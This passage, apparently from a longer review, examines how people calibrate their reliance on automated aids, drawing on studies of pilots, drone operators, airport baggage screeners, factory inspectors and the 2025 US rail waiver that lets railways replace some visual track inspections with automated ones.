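All three need a good estimate of the machine's current performance. That is hard to get in new conditions, because a detector's confidence can stay high while its accuracy falls.

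### A display that helped pilots

The best evidence for reliability displays comes from aviation. Ice can stall an aircraft's wing or its tail, and the pilot needs to know which, because pilots usually recover from a wing stall by pushing the nose down and from a tail stall by pulling it up. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes a survey in which 93% of 386 airline pilots said they detected ice mainly by looking for it. But pilots can't always see the tail, especially at night.

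McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested an automated aid that helped pilots detect and handle icing. Two groups of 15 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator. Both groups knew how reliable the aid was overall, but only one could also see the aid's confidence as it changed during the flight.

Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy more closely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work. The display may have given them a reason to doubt the aid's advice, and they could then tell from the aircraft's behaviour whether the doubt was justified.

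### Why the display may have worked better for pilots

Okamura and Yamada's participants also had a continuous reliability display, but without a cue they hardly reacted to a first storm that followed good weather. The two results are compatible because the pothole experiments had no group without a display, so the display may have helped there too, but not nearly enough for participants to adjust to the storm.

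Expertise is one possible reason for the difference. Instructor pilots know what ice does to an aircraft and are trained to keep checking their instruments. Okamura and Yamada's participants had learned their task a few minutes earlier, and had to steer the drone and watch a countdown clock while they inspected the road. The stakes differed too, since a pilot probably takes even a simulated stall more seriously than a crowd worker takes a missed pothole. Neither study varied expertise, training or stakes, so we can't tell from them how much each mattered.

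The pilots flew 28 approaches and the drone operators inspected 22 checkpoints, so the amount of practice probably explains less of the difference between them than feedback does. The pilots could feel whether the aircraft was recovering, but the drone operators never learned whether a report was right.

However, feedback doesn't guarantee that people will use a display. In *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, Price (2012) had people choose prescription drug plans with the help of an automated adviser. They saw its confidence as a number, bar, pie chart, colour, word or face, and learned after each choice how they had done. None of these displays improved trust or performance compared with no display. Price suspects that people may have judged the adviser by how often it had been right instead of how confident it was. She points out that more information can't help when a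 task already takes all of someone's attention, which could easily be true of a person steering a drone under time pressure.

Designers could make the display harder to overlook, but this can also lead people to follow poor recommendations. *Engineering visual displays to influence choice in automated decision support systems*, a 2018 dissertation, reports that emphasising certain information increased the share of people who chose an automated system's recommended route by as much as 15%. The emphasis also made people more likely to choose the recommended route when it was worse than the alternatives.

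### Confidence scores for individual items

A reliability display gives the same figure for every picture taken in the same fog, but a confidence score can separate the pictures in which a pothole is still visible from those in which it isn't.

People respond to an aid's confidence ratings. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss showed 41 students simulated radar images for one second each. An aid then rated the chance that the image contained a target at 25%, 50% or 75%. The ratings were accurate, so three-quarters of the images rated 75% contained a target. When the images were clear, students reported a target in 34% of those rated 25%, 52% of those rated 50% and 77% of those rated 75%.

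False alarms rose with the aid's rating, from 26% of target-free images rated 25% to 63% of those rated 75%. Spain and Bliss compare this increase to automation bias, but it makes sense to say "target" more readily when targets are more common, even though this causes more false alarms.

The students also seem to have made the mistake of matching their answers to the ratings, saying "target" about 75% of the time on clear images rated 75%. Their published hit and false-alarm figures imply that they were right about 70% of the time on those images. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had said "target" every time without looking. A drone operator would make a similar mistake if she pressed "Auto" 60% of the time because the drone was 60% reliable. If she was right 75% of the time by eye, she should have pressed "Manual" every time.

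The aid's reputation also mattered when the images were poor. Spain and Bliss told some students that the aid was highly advanced and others that it was obsolete. When the aid gave a rating of 50%, students who thought it was advanced reported a target in 66% of the poor images, compared with 53% for those who thought it was obsolete, although the ratings were equally accurate for both groups. People may rely on a well-regarded product most when they can't see well themselves.

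### When the scores are wrong

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested how people respond when an AI's stated confidence doesn't match its accuracy. They gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles with five possible answers each. People answered each puzzle, saw a simulated AI's answer labeled high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own. The AI was right about ten of the puzzles.

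Eight puzzles had well-calibrated labels, showing high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. Seven had miscalibrated labels, showing the reverse, and the remaining five had labels showing medium confidence. After people saw the advice, their accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with well-calibrated labels, but by only 2 points on those with miscalibrated ones.

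High confidence on the eight puzzles always meant that the answer was right, which is a much stricter meaning of "well calibrated" than usual. A machine that is 90% confident about each of 100 pictures is normally considered well calibrated if it gets ten of them wrong. Real software can't produce scores as reliable as those on the puzzles, so the 20-point gain is probably more than an inspector could expect.

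Everyone also saw a mix of eight good labels and seven bad ones, so confidence was almost no help in judging whether the AI was right, but people followed it anyway. The difference between 20 points and 2 therefore mostly measures how strongly people respond to a label, whether the label is good or bad. Fregosi and colleagues had no group without labels, so they couldn't test whether people would have done better without them. The puzzles also differed between the two conditions, and some may have been easier.

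Smaller errors in an AI's stated confidence can do harm too. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 126 people had to recognise cities from photographs with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's average stated confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third. Advice raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when the stated confidence was correct, by 7.2 when it was too high and by 6.5 when it was too low. Only about a quarter of those with an overconfident or underconfident AI noticed the problem.

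In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback during practice. About three-quarters now recognised the problem. Those who used the overconfident AI accepted less of its wrong advice, but they also rejected more of its correct advice, and their overall results did not improve significantly.

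People who learned that an AI overstated its confidence also lost trust in its answers, even though the answers were as accurate as before. They could instead have corrected the scores, for example by subtracting 10 from each if the AI overstated its confidence by 10 points. A drone operator who learns that confidence scores are too high in fog might similarly stop using the drone in sunshine.

The format of a score can also mislead people. Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, asked 104 people to match customers' emails with standard replies, which an AI had ranked. Half saw the AI's confidence as numbers and half as traffic lights. The AI put the right reply second for two of the ten emails:

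| Confidence in first (wrong) reply | Confidence in second (right) reply | People right with numbers | People right with lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (yellow) | 0.24 (red) | 96% | 84% |
| 0.57 (yellow) | 0.43 (yellow) | 66% | 88% |

When both replies had a yellow light, people had to think for themselves. When the correct reply had a red light, some people rejected it. Two emails are too few to rule out other explanations, and the groups also differed on an email where the AI was right. Still, coloured displays hide some differences and exaggerate others. Suppose a display turns from green to yellow when a drone's reliability falls below 80%, and the operator is right 75% of the time by eye. The drone could fall from 79% to 55% without any change in colour, although the operator would do better to rely on the drone at 79% and on their own judgement at 55%. The colour should change at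 the operator's own accuracy, which is 75% in this example.

### Robots that predict their own performance

The studies of scores mostly concern advice. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, studied a choice closer to the one between "Auto" and "Manual". They had 155 people guide a simulated robot across a partly hidden map, switching whenever they liked between driving it themselves and letting it drive. Participants lost a fraction of a bonus point for each manual move and five points for falling into a crater, which also ended the attempt.

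Before some attempts, the robot's software simulated the journey 100 times and reported its confidence in reaching the goal, on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". People failed less often with these reports than without any report, and did more of the driving themselves when the reported confidence was low. Their trust ratings hardly changed, so a report can affect how much people rely on a robot without much effect on their general trust in it.

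People also gave up more often when they saw a report. Giving up may have been sensible on a difficult map, but it also ruled out falling into a crater, so fewer failures don't necessarily mean better driving. Participants who got random reports tended to follow them as well.

Each report appeared before the journey began, and Conlon and colleagues warn that it can go out of date during a longer task. A drone that reports "very good" at take-off in sunshine may be flying through fog half an hour later. The robot's software also had an exact model of its simple world, but nobody has one for how fog will affect a drone's next picture.

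### Predicting who needs a cue

Okamura and Yamada's cue responds to choices the operator has already made. In *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, Fukuchi and Yamada (2023) tried to predict the next choice instead. Their participants worked with 60 images of distorted letters and numbers. For each image, they decided whether to read the characters themselves or leave the task to an AI, without first seeing the AI's answer. The cue was the AI's confidence about that image.

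Fukuchi and Yamada trained a model on the choices of 151 people who had seen the AI's confidence for anything from none of the images to all of them. For each new image, the model predicted how likely a person was to choose the AI with the cue (r_with) and without it (r_without). The software compared both predictions with the AI's estimated chance of success (p), and showed the cue if it would bring the person's reliance sufficiently closer to that chance:

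|r_without − p| − |r_with − p| > threshold

In one case, the AI had an 85% chance of success. The model predicted a 35% chance that the person would choose the AI without the cue and a 66% chance with it. The software showed the cue because it would reduce the gap between the person's chance of choosing the AI and the AI's chance of success from 50 points to 19. The person chose the AI, which was right.

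In the earlier group, people who saw fewer cues made worse choices. When the software selected the cues for 52 new participants, the number of cues made little difference. This suggests that well-chosen cues can replace a constant stream of information. But Fukuchi and Yamada recruited the two groups separately and excluded around 40% of each for failing a comprehension test.

The prediction could also be badly wrong. One person watched the AI fail three times in a row and stopped using it. The model still predicted a 96% chance that they would choose the AI for the next image, probably because that image had a blue background, which people had learned to associate with success. The person got no cue and wrongly handled the image themselves.

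The formula also has the wrong target. It treats reliance as ideal when it equals the AI's chance of success, so if the AI has a 70% chance, people should choose it 70% of the time. But participants got 84% of the images right on their own, and someone that accurate should never leave an image to an AI with a 70% chance of success. Fukuchi and Yamada acknowledge that their method ignores human ability. Okamura and Yamada's simpler rule does compare the person with the machine.

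### What the cues told people

In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), an experiment from the University of Western Australia, people managed uncrewed vehicles by agreeing or disagreeing with automated advice. The researchers varied the system's transparency, or how much people could see of the basis for its advice, and gave some participants feedback when their trust was inappropriate. Greater transparency made people more accurate, faster and less burdened. The feedback did not make them more accurate, with or without the extra transparency.

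The feedback was a reminder to take time and check the display carefully. It did not indicate whether people were trusting the system too much or too little, and they still had to work out which advice was wrong. Okamura and Yamada's written message also gave no reason, but it left people only one alternative.

A message can also lead people to trust a system more or less than its performance warrants. In *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect*, Perkins, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette (2021) report preliminary results from a ten-round search game. After each round, players decided whether to accept what a robot had found, without seeing it first. In one version, the robot did well in every round, but from the third round on it displayed messages saying it would have trouble identifying targets. The number of players who accepted its findings fell from 23 to 13. In another version, the robot did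 badly throughout but apologised and promised to improve, and the number rose from 10 to 18.

| Study | What people saw | When they saw it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okamura and Yamada | "This choice might not be a good idea" | After repeated unwise choices | Much more manual inspection in the first storm |
| Fukuchi and Yamada | The AI's confidence about one image | Before a choice, if the software predicted that it would help | Choices stayed about as good with fewer cues |
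| *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* | Advice to slow down and check the display | When trust was inappropriate | No gain in accuracy |
| Perkins and colleagues | A warning or apology about the robot's performance | After each round from the third | Reliance followed the message, even when it was misleading |

These studies differ in too many ways to show whether a cue's content or its timing matters more. But the difference between the first and third rows gives some reason to think that a cue needs to show whether the person is trusting the system too much or too little. Timing alone can't explain the difference, because both cues appeared in response to signs of poor calibration.

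Players in Perkins and colleagues' game began to ignore the messages after two rounds, probably because they saw the robot's score each time and could tell the messages were misleading. A drone operator gets no score after each picture, so she might follow a bad cue for much longer.

### The cost of wrong instructions

Okamura and Yamada's message was close to an instruction. Earlier research on icing compared instructions with plain information. Bragg and colleagues describe an experiment in which 27 commercial pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches. One group had a status display that showed whether the ice was on the wing or the tail, another had a command display that told them how to respond, and a third had neither. The displays were right 70% of the time.

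Pilots without a display stalled in 30% of cases. With a display, they stalled in 18% of cases when it was right and 89% when it was wrong. If these rates apply to all the icy approaches, a display that is right 70% of the time leads to more stalls than no display:

0.7 × 18% + 0.3 × 89% = 39%

By the same calculation, a display would have to be right about 83% of the time for its benefits to offset its harms. Wrong information was so harmful partly because the correct responses to wing and tail ice are nearly opposite.

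Wrong instructions on the command display did more harm than wrong information on the status display. A pilot who sees "tail ice" can check it against how the aircraft feels before acting, but an instruction gives the pilot less to check. Bragg and colleagues therefore recommend command displays when a pilot has to act immediately, and status displays when there is more time or a wrong action would be very serious.

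That advice suggests a drone operator should have a status display, because a pothole inspection can usually wait a few seconds. But Okamura and Yamada's reliability display was a status display, and it wasn't enough. A cue that gives its reason might help, such as "In this weather, the drone is right about half the time. People are usually right three times out of four." An operator could compare that with what she sees on the screen. The pothole experiments did not test such a message.

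### Why not let the system choose?

To show a calibration cue like Okamura and Yamada's, the software has to determine whether the person or the machine is currently better. But if it can do that, it could assign the checkpoint to the better one instead of relying on the operator to follow the cue.

The pothole results support this objection. People who saw the written message got 72% of the storm pictures right. If the software had assigned 14 of the 16 storm checkpoints to the operator (about as many as time allowed) and the other two to the drone, expected accuracy would have been about 82%. The objection also fits Fügener and colleagues' finding that people and an AI did better together only when the AI divided the work.

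One reply is that the operator should decide who does the inspection because she is responsible for the result. Fregosi and colleagues, for example, worry that misleading confidence scores could shift responsibility away from people in fields such as health care. This is a good argument against letting software assign a checkpoint to the drone, because then perhaps nobody looks at the picture, but a weak one against letting software assign it to the operator, who would make the report herself and be more clearly responsible for it than before. Following a prompt to press "Manual" does not take much judgement either. The right to overrule an assignment would protect her responsibility at least as well as a cue does.

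Some professionals may not want to calibrate their trust at the critical moment. Storath (2022) reports early feedback from pilots on an AI system for choosing where to divert a flight. The pilots wanted a guarantee that the system was trustworthy and refused to work out how far to trust it during an emergency. But they also preferred unobtrusive help to a ranked list of options, so they might not have welcomed a system that decided for them.

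Another reply is that a person should make the final decision because the software's estimates are uncertain. Whether this helps depends on how well the person can recognise the software's mistakes. Suppose the software recommends "Auto" or "Manual" at 100 checkpoints and is right at 80 of them. If it assigned the checkpoints itself, it would get 20 wrong. The table shows what happens if an operator decides instead.

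| Operator | Right recommendations she rejects | Wrong recommendations she follows | Total wrong choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects 40% of all recommendations | 32 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 44 |
| Rejects 10% of right ones and 70% of wrong ones | 8 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 14 |

The operator improves on automatic assignment only if she rejects more wrong recommendations than right ones. Right ones are four times as common here, so she has to be more than four times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one. If the software were right 95% of the time, she would have to be more than 19 times as likely.

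People in several of these experiments could not do that. Conlon and colleagues' participants tended to follow random reports, and many of Perkins and colleagues' players at first believed a robot whose record contradicted its messages. McGuirl and Sarter's pilots did better because they had their own evidence from the aircraft. An uncertain estimate is therefore a reason to leave the choice to the operator only if she has some way to notice when it is wrong.

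The most convincing reply is that the operator may have information that the software lacks. She may know that she is tired, that the camera lens is dirty or that children cycle to school along this road. She may also know how sure she is about a particular picture. Two of Fukuchi and Yamada's participants said they had used the AI when they weren't confident in their own answers, but the study's software couldn't take that confidence into account.

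How useful this knowledge is depends on the gap in performance between the person and the machine. In the storms in Okamura and Yamada's study, the drone did so badly that "Auto" would be the better choice only for an operator who was very tired or very bad at spotting potholes. In good weather, the gap was small enough that the better choice could depend on the operator. Software could therefore assign the clear cases, while letting the operator overrule it, and leave the close ones to her, since a wrong choice there makes little difference.

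This arrangement works only if the software correctly identifies the clear cases. In unfamiliar weather or on an unfamiliar road surface, its accuracy estimates may be as poor as its inspections. Checking a few results on the road would then be more useful than any display, whether the software or the operator makes the choice.

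## Evidence from working inspectors

People who inspect for a living know what defects look like and answer for their mistakes, so they might use a machine more sensibly than the students and crowd workers in most experiments. Researchers have tested this mainly with airport security screeners and factory workers. In these studies, the machine gives advice and its reliability stays constant, so the results can show how well inspectors use it, but not whether they notice when it becomes less reliable.

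### Airport screeners and false alarms

Airport screeners search X-ray images of bags for bombs, guns and knives. Some airports have software that draws a red frame around anything that might be explosive. The screener then either clears the alarm or sends the bag to a colleague, who opens it or tests it for traces of explosives.

Hügli (also spelled Huegli), Merks and Schwaninger (2020) had 122 screeners work with simulated versions of such software. The figures in the table come from *Science & Security* (2021), the newsletter of CASRA, a Swiss research centre for airport security.

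| Software | Explosives it alarms on | Harmless bags it alarms on | Share of alarms that are true | Share of alarms screeners followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of airports at the time | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Set to raise fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| Switched on for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

The close match between the last two columns suggests that screeners adjusted their trust to each version's accuracy, but part of the match would appear even if they hadn't. For example, a screener might always follow two-thirds of true alarms and a tenth of false ones, because she can see for herself that most false alarms are harmless. She would follow 27% of alarms when 30% are true and 38% when 50% are true, without having learned anything about the software. The observed rise from 28% to 48% is larger, so the screeners probably did adapt, but by less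 than the table suggests.

With the typical software, screeners ignored about half of the true alarms on bare explosives, which lack wires and a detonator and can look like a harmless lump. They also dismissed most of the false alarms, so few passengers would have had to wait for a search, but a missed bomb does far more harm than an unnecessary search.

Alarms are also true much less often at a real checkpoint than in the experiment. Only one or two bags in 100 appear to contain explosives, even counting the fake images that airports insert to keep screeners alert. If 10 bags in 1,000 do, the typical software raises about 9 true alarms and 198 false ones, so about 4% of its alarms are true. Newer scanners are better, but if one flagged 80% of explosives and 5% of harmless bags, only about 14% of its alarms would be true. If screeners believe alarms in proportion to how often they are true,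 they will ignore more of them at work.

### When screeners can't judge the alarm

Screeners use alarms best when they can see the bomb themselves. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, tested 98 screeners on bombs hidden inside laptops and other electronic devices. One group worked without software. The other two had software that alarmed on 75% of the bombs and 9% of the other images. One of these two groups inspected devices placed separately in trays, and the other inspected devices packed inside bags, which made the bombs harder to see.

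The screeners knew the software's hit and false-alarm rates and had practised with feedback, but they followed only 58% of the true alarms for bombs in trays and 46% for bombs in bags. When the software missed a bomb, the screeners also missed it 60% of the time in trays and 82% in bags. Altogether they found about half of the bombs in trays and about 40% in bags, whereas the software raised an alarm on 75%.

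Huegli and colleagues conclude that screeners relied too much on the software when it raised no alarm. They may be right, but screeners could also miss a bomb that the software failed to flag because it was nearly invisible. Separating the two explanations requires knowing how often the group without software missed the same bombs, and the published comparison leaves that group out.

Screeners did far better with similar software in a later experiment, reported in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025). The experiment gave 99 screeners software that again alarmed on 75% of the bombs, which were not built into electronic devices. The screeners found between 90% and 93% of the bombs. Even if they found every bomb the software flagged, they must also have found at least 60% of those it missed.

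The two experiments used different people, and nearly half of the screeners in the earlier one had less than a year's experience, so the bombs may not explain the whole difference. But the difference was in the same direction in the comparison between trays and bags, which were randomly assigned to screeners. Screeners made the worst use of the software on the images where they most needed help. Drone operators may do the same in thick fog.

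In the 2025 experiment, the software also sometimes framed a harmless object in a bag that had a knife elsewhere in it. Screeners could usually tell that the alarm was wrong, but a group that often got such alarms found about 8 percentage points fewer knives than a group whose false alarms all came on harmless bags. Some screeners may have stopped looking once they had dealt with the red frame.

Trust ratings were of little use for predicting any of this. In the 2022 experiment, they had no significant relationship with how often screeners followed an alarm or accepted the lack of one. In the 2025 experiment, they averaged about 3 out of 7 whichever kind of false alarm the software raised.

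### Taking the decision away from the screener

An airport can also send every bag with an alarm straight to the second search. The 2022 figures allow a rough estimate of what this would achieve. If the search always found the bomb, and screeners still spotted as many of the bombs without an alarm, detection would rise to

0.75 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 85% with the devices in trays

0.75 + 0.25 × 0.18 = 80% with the devices in bags

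The price would be about eight more unnecessary searches per 100 harmless bags.

Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, found that sending bags with software alarms to a search gave better detection than letting screeners clear the alarms, with slightly more false alarms. In the same study, screeners with less than a year's experience gained a great deal from the software even when they could clear its alarms themselves.

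This is a strong case for letting a machine overrule a professional when doing so leads to more human attention. Huegli and colleagues still want screeners to look at every image, because screeners find bombs that the software misses.

### Do professionals judge a machine better than students?

In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2019) compared 30 certified screeners with 31 students on images that might contain a gun or a knife. Half of each group had an aid that was right 75% of the time. It always raised an alarm when there was a weapon, but it sometimes framed the wrong object or raised an alarm on a harmless bag.

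Screeners followed 76% of the aid's alarms, and students followed 58%. When the aid reported no target, screeners agreed 96% of the time and students 88%. Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that experience helped the screeners estimate how reliable the aid was.

Someone who spotted every weapon and ignored the aid would produce much the same figures. They would agree with most of its alarms, since most were for bags that contained a weapon, and with all of its "no target" results. The aid also improved the students' detection but not the screeners', which fits the idea that screeners hardly used it. Three of the 15 screeners who could switch it on never did. The study may be evidence that professionals calibrate their trust in such an aid more accurately, but it is better evidence that they need the aid less.

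### Factory workers with a map of the defect

Explaining the machine's result can help inspectors who know the product well. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland, who had 13.8 years of experience on average. Each worker judged 200 pictures of circuit boards, 28 of them defective, with a picture of a faultless board for comparison.

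Every worker saw an AI system's quality score from 0 to 100. Half also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking where the system suspected a defect. The researchers told everyone that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the system could be wrong, but not how often.

| | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct AI results followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | – |
| Wrong AI results overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |
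| Defective boards found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Average of accuracy on defective and on sound boards | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |

Judging from its scores, the AI was wrong about five of the 200 pictures, missing two of the 28 defective boards and rejecting three of the 172 sound ones. A worker with the score alone corrected about four of those five mistakes but overruled about 13 correct results, and so did worse than the AI. A worker with the heatmap corrected nearly all five and overruled about three correct results.

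The AI was right 97.5% of the time, so correct results were 39 times as common as wrong ones. To improve on it, workers had to be more than 39 times as likely to reject a wrong result as a correct one. They were about 13 times as likely with the score alone and about 69 times as likely with the heatmap. Skilled people with good evidence can therefore improve on a machine this accurate, though the rejection rate for wrong results is based on only five pictures.

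Heatmaps affected radiologists differently. Senoner and colleagues asked 113 of them to look for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, again with either a score alone or a score and a heatmap. Radiologists with the heatmap followed more of the AI's correct results (82.1% versus 72.4%) but overruled fewer of the wrong ones (50.8% versus 57.7%). The heatmap seems to have made them more willing to agree with the AI in general. Their accuracy still improved, because the AI was right on 45 of the 50 images.

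As with the hidden bombs, the explanation seems to have helped most where people could check it. A factory worker can compare a marked spot with the same spot on a faultless board to see whether a component is missing, but a radiologist has no faultless copy of the patient's lungs to compare with.

Senoner and colleagues mention dust and changes in lighting as possible causes of error in such a system, but they didn't vary either. If a factory lamp failed, the heatmap might highlight areas all over boards that have no defects, which would at least be easy to notice. It might also stay blank over a defect in shadow, and a worker who had learned to look at the coloured areas would have less reason to search there.

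### What infrastructure professionals say

Surveys also suggest that engineers want to see the reasons for a machine's result. In *What Makes Infrastructure Professionals Trust Explainable AI?* (*Scientific Reports*), Nandi (2026) reports on a survey of infrastructure engineers, planners and managers. Respondents who thought that an AI system's workings were visible, that its reasoning was easy to follow and that somebody was accountable for its decisions reported more trust in it. Those in more digitally ready organisations reported better decisions, but digital readiness was not linked to trust in the same way.

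*Typology of civil engineers' mental model about artificial intelligence* found that civil engineers view AI differently, with some caring most about profitable results and others about accuracy. It concluded that engineers will not come to trust an AI system professionally unless they can trace how it reached its decision.

These studies record opinions, which were a poor guide to what baggage screeners did. Respondents who answer every question favourably will also make trust and good decisions appear related. Still, the answers agree with what Balfe and colleagues observed among railway signallers, for whom understanding the automation mattered more than its reliability. Engineers who sign off a bridge may need reasons they can defend to somebody else, which a percentage does not give them.

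### Trust as a company's decision

Inspectors often cannot choose how far to rely on a machine, because an employer or regulator has already decided. In the United States, for example, federal rules require people to inspect busy main railway tracks twice a week, on foot or from a vehicle on the track. Railways may run automated inspections as often as they like, but FreightWaves' *FRA slows Class I railroad implementation of improved track and train inspections* explains that they need a waiver from the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) to do fewer visual ones.

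The automated systems measure the shape of the track. Sensors on a rail vehicle record how far apart the rails are, whether each runs straight and level, how much higher one is than the other, and how quickly that difference changes. The systems also check whether trains can safely take the curves at the permitted speed. The vehicle can run by itself or as part of an ordinary train.

Two track inspectors at the railway company CSX listed problems that a person can see but automated systems don't measure, including cracks in joints and switches, defective ties, washouts, and conditions that cause defects, such as poor drainage. They spoke to the World Socialist Web Site, which opposes the cuts to human inspection, for *US railroad CSX plans to reduce human track inspections following government waiver* (2026). One added that the automated vehicles keep to the same tracks, so some tracks in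 his territory never get an automated inspection. He valued the vehicles' measurements, but said that many inspectors have only just gained access to them or still have none.

In April 2025, the Association of American Railroads asked for permission to replace most visual inspections with automated ones. The Federal Railroad Administration (2025) granted part of the request that December, for five years.

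| | Railways' request | What the FRA allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection of busy main track | Twice a month | Once a week |
| Automated inspection | Monthly | At least monthly |
| Time to act on a severe geometry defect | 48 hours | None: at once |
| Time to act on any other geometry defect | 72 hours | 24 hours |

"Severe" here means the track would meet the rules only if trains slowed down by at least two speed classes. The time limits start when a qualified employee has reviewed the data, and the railway must complete that review promptly. Somebody must also check every defect on site.

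A railway keeps the waiver for a group of lines only while the machines find no more than 2 geometry defects, and no more than 0.1 severe ones, per 100 miles tested. If either rate exceeds its limit, visual inspections go back to twice a week from the next inspection week until both rates are within the limits. The railways had proposed going back to twice-weekly inspections only after they had exceeded the limits for two months in a row.

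### The railways' case and the union's case

The railways argue that machines find geometry defects earlier, often before an inspector could see them, so crews can repair the track before it becomes dangerous. Fewer visual inspections would also mean fewer injuries to inspectors, who could spend more time on the riskiest places. As evidence, the companies cite trials in which defects became rarer. The Hill's *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology* reports their claim that safety improved in long trials by BNSF and Norfolk Southern even when visual inspections fell from twice a week to twice a month.

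The Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes Division, the union that represents track workers, also wants more automated inspection, but in addition to the existing visual inspections. It says machines can detect only 26% of track defects and only a person can detect the other 74%, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026). FreightWaves' *Feds OK automation, say railroads can make fewer visual track safety checks* reports that the union also expects the waiver to eliminate jobs. Members of the U.S. Senate (2025) took a similar position on safety, supporting the technology but warning the FRA against letting railways become "overly reliant" on it.

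Each side has a financial interest, and neither side's main figure is conclusive. During the trials, railways added automated inspections while some of them also cut visual ones. The drop in geometry defects may show that the added inspections work, which the union accepts, but it is not evidence about cracked joints or washouts, which the machines do not measure. Several railways in the trials never went below the required number of visual inspections, and the FRA concluded only that the trials had shown "potential safety benefits".

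The union's 26% is a share of defects, and it doesn't take into account how likely each defect is to cause a derailment. If geometry defects caused most derailments, a machine that found only those could still prevent more accidents than a person who found everything else. Neither side's figure measures how many derailments the second visual inspection each week prevents, which is the number that matters. The waiver may help to estimate this, because railways have to report each month how far they have reduced visual inspections and list every derailment on the lines concerned.

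Some of the disagreement arises because defects develop at different speeds. If inspections are evenly spaced, a defect that only a person can see is present for an average of 1.75 days before the next inspection on a twice-weekly schedule, 3.5 days on a weekly one and about 7.5 days on the twice-monthly one that the railways wanted. An exact monthly measurement may be better than visual inspections, however frequent, for a rail that drifts out of line over months, but every extra day matters for a washout after a storm.

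### CSX and Norfolk Southern

The World Socialist Web Site, quoting the union, reports that CSX told the FRA it would start using the waiver on 1 July 2026. The Altoona Mirror, also citing the union, reports that Norfolk Southern's line through Altoona, Pennsylvania, came under the waiver on 2 August. Four trains derailed just west of the city in 2026, two of them after that date, on 11 August and 23 October.

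Those derailments are not evidence against automated inspection. Norfolk Southern told the newspaper that it had not reduced visual inspections in the region and used automated ones only as a supplement. If that is true, the derailments can't be blamed on a cut in visual inspections. The newspaper's report also does not trace them to a defect that the machines should have found.

The case also shows that having permission to rely on a machine doesn't mean relying on it. Anyone who counted the lines under the waiver as automated would include Altoona, where people were still inspecting as often as the ordinary rules require.

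### Who notices when conditions change

A drone operator can respond to fog at the next checkpoint, but the railway waiver schedules human inspections in advance, so nobody decides whether to trust the machine on each stretch of track. This protects inspections from some of the failings of individual judgement. An inspector can't skip the weekly visit just because the machine has performed well for a month, and a person looks at the track even when nobody suspects a problem.

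An inspection schedule doesn't change after a storm unless somebody overrides it. The FRA's reporting form has categories for extra inspections after severe weather, in heat or cold, and on the initiative of an inspector or manager. These extra inspections depend on people who know the line, and an inspector who never sees the machine's measurements has little basis for judging when they have become doubtful.

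The waiver's automatic safeguard increases visual inspections when the machine reports too many defects, so it does not respond when the machine starts missing them. Suppose a railway tests 400 miles of track with 12 geometry defects. If the machine finds all 12, it reports 3 per 100 miles, and visual inspections go back to twice a week. If a sensor has drifted and the machine finds only 6, it reports 1.5 per 100 miles, and the railway may continue with one visual inspection a week, although the track is no better.

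Checking each reported defect on site would not reveal geometry defects that the machine failed to report, but the weekly visual inspections might. Railways must also record whether the system was working properly during each run. The FRA can send its own measuring vehicles over the same track and compare the results, though the waiver conditions set no timetable for these comparisons. It can suspend a railway's waiver if the equipment proves inadequate.
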